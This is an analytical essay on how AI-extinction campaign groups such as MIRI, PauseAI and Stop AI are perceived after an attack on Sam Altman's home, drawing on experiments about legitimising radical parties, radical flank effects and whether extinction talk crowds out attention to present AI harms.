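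Both groups condemned the attack within days, as did others who warn of extinction. Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

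The details about the suspect's role come from groups with reputations to protect, but investigators can check them against the servers' records. PauseAI even volunteered the awkward detail that a moderator began deleting the man's messages after the attack. This was routine when the group banned someone, and it continued until colleagues realised that investigators might need the messages. If a reporter had discovered the deletions first, they could have looked like a cover-up, much as Yudkowsky's ban had looked like a confession of belief. PauseAI gave reporters its main facts within days, whereas LessWrong's users could not explain themselves on their own forum for years.

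### Assigning the blame

PauseAI was drawn into the argument over who was responsible despite its candour. Some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Fortune published the Associated Press report by Lozano and Oyekanmi under a headline that called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer", a label that isn't in their text.

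Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blamed apocalyptic talk for radicalising young followers, pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore never advocates violence. She also said there had been warning signs all along, such as in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place because of Sam Kirchner's alleged threats. Goldman reported no contact between Kirchner and the April suspect, but people who hear about both men together will probably see a pattern.

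Elmore expelled Kirchner and his Stop AI co-founder from PauseAI ("I kicked them out", she said), but people still connected the two groups. Goldman's article explained how PauseAI and Stop AI differ, but covered them together as groups with similar names that now faced questions. Elmore, who had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, complained that people were smearing PauseAI. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said some of its members felt anxious about the association.

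Nothing in these reports suggests that either group planned or encouraged the attack. But the suspect spent time on both groups' forums, and a critic can fairly ask whether a warning was an adequate response to the ambiguous message. Whether talk of extinction can drive people to violence is a broader question, and his lawyer's account of psychosis makes it harder to answer in his case. PauseAI's statement also went beyond what was known at the time when it described the attack as the work of "a lone individual", since police were still looking for a possible accomplice two months later.

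Altman's response was milder than some of his peers' responses. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

None of these remarks shows what the wider public concluded. PauseAI says that most people already want a pause in advanced AI. Even if that is right, someone can support that policy without having heard of PauseAI, or having heard of it only because of the attack. To measure the damage to the group's reputation, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample whether they knew of it and what they thought of it, ideally with answers from before April 2026 to compare.

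### Suspicion in universities

The evidence about researchers is more direct but comes from only a few people. In 2014, during Alexander Kruel's truce with MIRI, a doctoral student said others had advised him not to cite Yudkowsky after supervisors or colleagues found embarrassing quotations. This is a clear case of stigma by association, because an embarrassing remark made elsewhere is a poor guide to whether a particular paper is sound.

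*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes academics who describe a more general wariness. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

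Krueger has also written on LessWrong about what puts established researchers off. One example is the claim, related to the basilisk, that AIs might base their decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. He wrote that such claims lead some academics to place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure.

LessWrong's users have long argued about the drawbacks of seeming odd. The forum's entry on the basilisk cites Peter Hurford's view that someone who promotes several strange ideas at once makes it much less likely that people will take any of them seriously. Ozy Frantz argues instead that a writer who sounds conventional for years gathers an audience that will recoil from her one unusual idea, while an openly odd writer attracts readers who like new ideas. Both effects seem plausible. The same posts could have attracted some keen contributors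 to LessWrong and put off computer science professors.

Other academic complaints are about how these groups publish rather than how strange they seem. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write such papers. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once they have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. A professor who doesn't cite this work may never have come across it, or may doubt that anyone independent has checked it.

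That second doubt has some support. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine had a substantial discussion of remaining risks or limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. The pilot included no papers from other parts of AI, so it can't show that alignment researchers are unusually careless. But it does give sceptics a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the story of Roko's basilisk.

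Testimony from one student and two academics establishes that stigma occurs, but it can't show how many papers went uncited or how many students chose another subject because of it. One way to measure the stigma would be to send academics the same abstract, with MIRI's name on half the copies and a university's on the rest, and compare how they rate the quality of the work.

### When warnings seem to come true

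Reputations can also recover. As the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream, Transformer reports, safety research has gained ground in ordinary computer science departments, and Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. (Transformer has a stake in this, since its main funder is the former Open Philanthropy.)

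Academics may have changed course for reasons besides better evidence of danger. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that their colleagues had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Growing interest in a subject therefore doesn't prove that professors now think its pioneers were right.

Some of the arguments that once made AI-risk groups look foolish have weakened. RationalWiki's article on the basilisk opens with a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen that the smartest people he knew who worked on AI considered the scaremongering from outside the field "lunacy". That remark has become much less persuasive since people at Anthropic and Meta issued their own warnings in the autumn of 2026.

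The kind of credit Dylan Matthews gave effective altruists applies only to a forecast. Progress in AI can make an old forecast look better, but it doesn't make the basilisk ban look wiser or undo any damage the April attack did to PauseAI.

The reputation of AI risk as a subject may recover more fully than that of the groups that first promoted it. A professor who once thought alignment was for cranks can now supervise a thesis on it and draw on papers from the large AI laboratories, but still tell the student not to cite Yudkowsky.

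## What recognition does to everyone who is watching

A university's praise for MIRI's draft treaty may reach students, donors, reporters and legislators as well as MIRI's staff. Most of these outsiders will never read the treaty, but the praise may change their opinion of MIRI even if MIRI does nothing differently.

### When a mainstream party recognises a pariah

The closest experiments are about radical right parties. Daur (2024), in *Legitimize or Delegitimize?*, asked whether voters start to see a shunned party as legitimate once a mainstream party treats it that way. A party counts as legitimate here if voters think it is democratic and doesn't threaten democracy.

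Daur compared two countries whose conservatives had made opposite choices. Germany's Christian Democrats refused to work with the Alternative for Germany (AfD). Daur coded 371 statements they made about the AfD in a leading newspaper between 2017 and 2020. In 2020, 81% portrayed it as undemocratic and 5% as democratic. Sweden's main conservative party, the Moderates, had once shunned the Sweden Democrats, a party with neo-Nazi roots, but began exploring cooperation in 2019. By 2020–21, only 8% of the Moderates' coded statements portrayed the Sweden Democrats as undemocratic and 59% portrayed them as democratic.

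Swedish voters also viewed their radical right party more favorably than Germans viewed theirs. That might be because of what the conservatives said, or because the Sweden Democrats had expelled many extremists while the AfD was becoming more radical. To separate these explanations, Daur ran experiments with 2,079 German adults in January 2021 and 2,029 Swedish adults in March 2022.

Some participants read four mock newspaper articles in which conservative politicians took a friendly line on the radical right party. Others read hostile versions, and a control group read no articles. The German articles covered an invented dispute over whether the Christian Democrats should boycott a school panel debate because the AfD would be there. The Swedish ones covered a real dispute over whether the Sweden Democrats should get ministerial posts.

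| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Friendly minus hostile, Germany | Friendly minus hostile, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| How legitimate the party is | 9 points | 3 points |
| Tolerance, such as letting the party speak in schools and hold demonstrations | 8 points | Almost none |
| Support for the friendly position in the dispute | 14 points | 8 points |

Participants chose from five answers to each question, 25 points apart, so a nine-point effect means that Germans moved by a little over a third of one step on average, not that 9% of people changed their minds. The Swedish effect on legitimacy was smaller, probably because Swedes had been hearing the friendly message for years.

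The hostile articles hardly changed anyone's view of either party's legitimacy, compared with reading nothing. This is unsurprising in Germany, where people had already heard such criticism. But Sweden's conservatives had mostly stopped making it, and Daur infers that a mainstream party can't easily take recognition back. He admits that condemnation may never have worked, or that other parties may have already persuaded everyone who was open to it. The hostile articles did make Swedes less willing to give the Sweden Democrats ministerial posts, as the conservatives advised.

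Some Swedes read the conservatives' friendly message alongside criticism of the Sweden Democrats from the small Centre Party, and the criticism didn't weaken the message's effect at all. In Germany, the friendly message also had an effect of about 7 points on people who supported neither party, compared with 13 points among the Christian Democrats' own supporters.

Ekholm, Bäck and Renström (2022), in *Sympathizing With the Radical Right*, measured liking instead of legitimacy. In April 2018, before that year's Swedish election, they surveyed 1,133 members of an online panel. One group read an invented news article saying that more and more MPs were open to cooperating with the Sweden Democrats. The rest read that MPs were still against it, or read nothing. In the first group, 16.3% gave the party one of the top two scores on a seven-point liking scale, compared with 11.8% of the rest.

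The effect was largest among people who said prejudiced thoughts didn't bother them. For those least bothered, the estimated chance of liking the party rose from about 18% to 34%. There was no clear effect among the roughly one-third of participants who tried hardest to avoid prejudice. Ekholm and colleagues think recognition weakened a social norm that had been holding people back. But the article also suggested the party had cleaned up its agenda, so some readers may have liked it more because they thought it had improved.

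Something similar could happen with AI. A civil servant who privately worries about extinction, but keeps quiet for fear of sounding odd, might speak up after a government department credits MIRI. People would see that as damage or progress depending on whether they share the worry. An experiment can measure how much recognition helps a view spread, but not whether the view deserves to spread.

The comparison has limits. Both experiments measured opinions straight after people read made-up articles, and neither tracked whether the effect lasted or whether anyone joined a party. Daur expected people to follow mainstream parties because voters trust them to judge who is democratic. People might trust a university at least as much to judge a technical paper, but they may not care what it thinks of a campaign group.

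### A milder group with more extremists in it

If recognition does bring in new members, a group can become milder on average while its extreme wing grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has 1,000 members and 5% are extreme, say because they would excuse violence. A respected institution praises the group, the extreme share falls to 4%, and membership rises.

| | Members | Extreme share | Extreme members |
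|---|---|---|---|
| Before the praise | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| After, if membership grows by 30% | 1,300 | 4% | 52 |
| After, if membership grows by 20% | 1,200 | 4% | 48 |

The number of extreme members stays at 50 if membership grows by exactly 25%, because 4% of 1,250 is 50. With less growth than that the number falls, and with more it rises. In general:

break-even growth = (old extreme share ÷ new extreme share) − 1

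If praise halved the share of extreme members from 5% to 2.5%, the group would have more of them than before only if its total membership more than doubled.

In the 30% case, it may be that nobody has become more moderate. If all 50 original extremists kept their views, and two of the 300 newcomers were extreme, the share would still fall from 5% to 4%. Surveys before and after would make it seem that praise had worked, when the group had only attracted milder people. A researcher would have to survey the original members again to find out whether any of them had changed.

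The share of extremists in a group affects who wins a vote on its tactics and what a newcomer hears at her first meeting. The number matters more for the risk of violence, because one person can commit an attack. It also matters where the two extra extremists came from. If both held their views before joining, there are no more extremists in the country than before, and the two now have fellow members who may argue with them.

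Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI-risk group. In the 2018 Swedish experiment, the share of people who said they liked the party was 38% higher among those who read about recognition (16.3% versus 11.8%), which is above the 25% threshold. But saying you like a party in a survey takes little effort, and far fewer people would join PauseAI than would praise it in a survey.

### When radicals make moderates look reasonable

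Onlookers also compare groups with each other. The radical flank effect is how a movement's radical wing affects support for its moderate wing. It can be positive, if the moderates look sensible next to the radicals, or negative, if people decide the whole movement is unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with 1,116 American participants who read about two animal rights groups. The first group's goals and tactics varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animal products, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The second group was the same for everyone, a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms and meat companies'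 headquarters.

Participants supported the mild group slightly more when the first group used radical tactics (5.25 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). A second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, had a similar result. When the first group's members damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars, instead of marching and holding teach-ins, average support for the mild group was 73 out of 100 rather than 69, and people were slightly more willing to sign its petition or attend its event.

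Radical demands, by contrast, did not increase support for the mild group in either experiment, although people in the first experiment identified with it slightly more. Yet radical demands greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

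This distinction matters for AI because MIRI and PauseAI make radical demands by lawful means. If the results apply to them, those demands lose them supporters without making milder campaigns look better. A milder organisation that credited MIRI's work would then be blurring a contrast that gives it little benefit. Stop AI is more like the radical groups in the experiments because its members break the law, though blocking an office door is much less extreme than throwing stones at people's cars.

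It seems to follow that moderates who embrace a group with radical tactics will lose the benefit of the contrast. Simpson and colleagues didn't test this, but they thought the benefit would shrink, and might reverse, if a movement's opponents convinced the public that its two wings were closely aligned. Dossier's article on a "Doomer" coalition encourages readers to see the wings of the AI-risk movement that way.

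The preprint *They're going too far* comes closer to a test, with an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. The presence of radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed those actions.

So a moderate campaign group that endorsed Stop AI's blockades would probably lose any benefit from the contrast. The Austrian result is much weaker evidence on whether the same group could safely cite a MIRI paper, because the moderates in the experiment endorsed radical actions, not research. The result also concerns campaigners who want public support. A university doesn't need to look moderate next to Stop AI, so it has no contrast to lose, although its praise might still confuse the public about which groups belong together.

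Distancing also helps only if the public hears about it. Reporters still covered PauseAI and Stop AI together after PauseAI broke with Stop AI's founders.

Evidence from a real campaign is weaker but points the same way. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, a summary by the research organisation Social Change Lab. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

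There was no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other climate news could explain part of the rise. The first survey may also have made people more aware of Just Stop Oil. The protests may have divided people. Among those who had felt little connection to a moderate climate organisation beforehand, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies.

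Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters and for climate policies, and that a moderate group gained nothing. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, a radical wing increased support for the moderates in a British campaign about sustainable university catering. In the other, about an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers an experiment in which extreme protests made people like the protesters less but worry more about climate change.

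According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher at the university, suggests that German drivers may have seen road blockades as a moral violation similar to violence. If he is right, the audience's view of a tactic matters more than whether it is legal. Blocking a company's entrance annoys far fewer people than blocking a motorway, so the public might react less strongly to Stop AI than to Just Stop Oil.

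None of these studies was about AI. When the first public protests against catastrophic AI risk took place in 2023, nobody had done significant research on whether they worked, according to *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which used European protests against genetically modified crops as a guide. There is still no known experiment on whether Stop AI helps or harms PauseAI, or whether either affects support for milder safety organisations. It would be cheap to run one by replacing the climate groups in the Austrian design with AI groups.

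### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics worry less about who gains respect than about other problems losing attention. If officials spend more time on extinction, they may spend less on biased algorithms, fraud or lost jobs. Many people made this argument after the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023. In June, the journal Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity was hindering effective regulation of the harms AI was already causing. Others replied that people can care about both, but neither side offered much evidence.

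Events over the rest of that year give the claim little support. In October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that extinction talk could divert resources, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI safety summit in November fits the critics' claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms.

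Foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, following a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the publicity about extinction.

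Google searches show much the same pattern. Interest in the best-known critics of present harms and their organisations was mostly at least as high after the spring as before it. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 that adjusts for general interest in AI, interest in extinction risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in these people and topics.

There were exceptions in both directions. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches about AI and copyright were about 0.3 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise predict, searches for "AI ethics" were about 0.1 lower, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were about 0.3 higher. These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is surely false, since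 a lawsuit or a new product could. Total searches about copyright and AI ethics rose after the spring, so any crowding out only slowed their growth.

These figures can't rule out that present harms would have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also end in 2023, and critics repeated the complaint when laboratory staff issued their warnings in the autumn of 2026. To test the complaint now, someone would need to count hearings, grants and news stories on present harms before and after September 2026, and compare them with the same counts for a subject the warnings shouldn't affect.

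How an olive branch affects attention also depends on what the giver praises. An official who thanks PauseAI UK for its letter to Google DeepMind draws attention to disclosure, which people worried about bias also want. If she invites PauseAI to lecture on extinction, she fills an hour that could have gone to another speaker.

### Whether careful praise legitimises less

The friendly politicians in Daur's articles judged a whole party. In the German version, they said that voters had elected the AfD and that it was therefore democratic, so the Christian Democrats shouldn't treat it differently from other parties. In the Swedish version, they said that the Sweden Democrats had really changed. A researcher who writes that PauseAI UK was right about Google's missing report is judging only that claim. Her praise will probably improve PauseAI's general standing less than a statement that PauseAI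 is now a respectable organisation would.

Stating a disagreement might limit the effect further, but criticism from the Centre Party made no difference in the Swedish experiment, which is some reason for doubt. That criticism came from a different party, though, so readers could have attributed it to rivalry. They can't do that when the person who praises PauseAI's letter also says that its call for a pause is a mistake, but they may remember the praise and forget the objection.

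The evidence on invitations is harder to interpret because the friendly German articles expressed willingness to share a panel with the AfD and also called the party democratic. Readers may have responded to either, so a university deciding whether to share a stage with Stop AI can't tell from this experiment whether a disclaimer would help.

None of the experiments described here compared specific praise with general praise, or tested what happens when someone praises and criticises a group in the same text. A researcher could do both with a university press release about MIRI's draft treaty. She would randomly assign each participant to read one of these versions, or nothing:

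- general praise for MIRI
- praise for one named part of the treaty
- the same specific praise, followed by a statement that the university thinks MIRI's forecast of extinction is wrong

She would then ask everyone how good the treaty is, how likely extinction is, how much they trust MIRI, and whether they would consider joining a campaign group. If careful praise works as its supporters hope, the last version should raise people's opinion of the treaty without changing their estimate of the risk.

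If people's ratings typically vary by about 30 points out of 100, she would need roughly 1,600 participants for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the three points Daur found in Sweden. She should also show some participants only the headline, because many readers of a press release will read no further.
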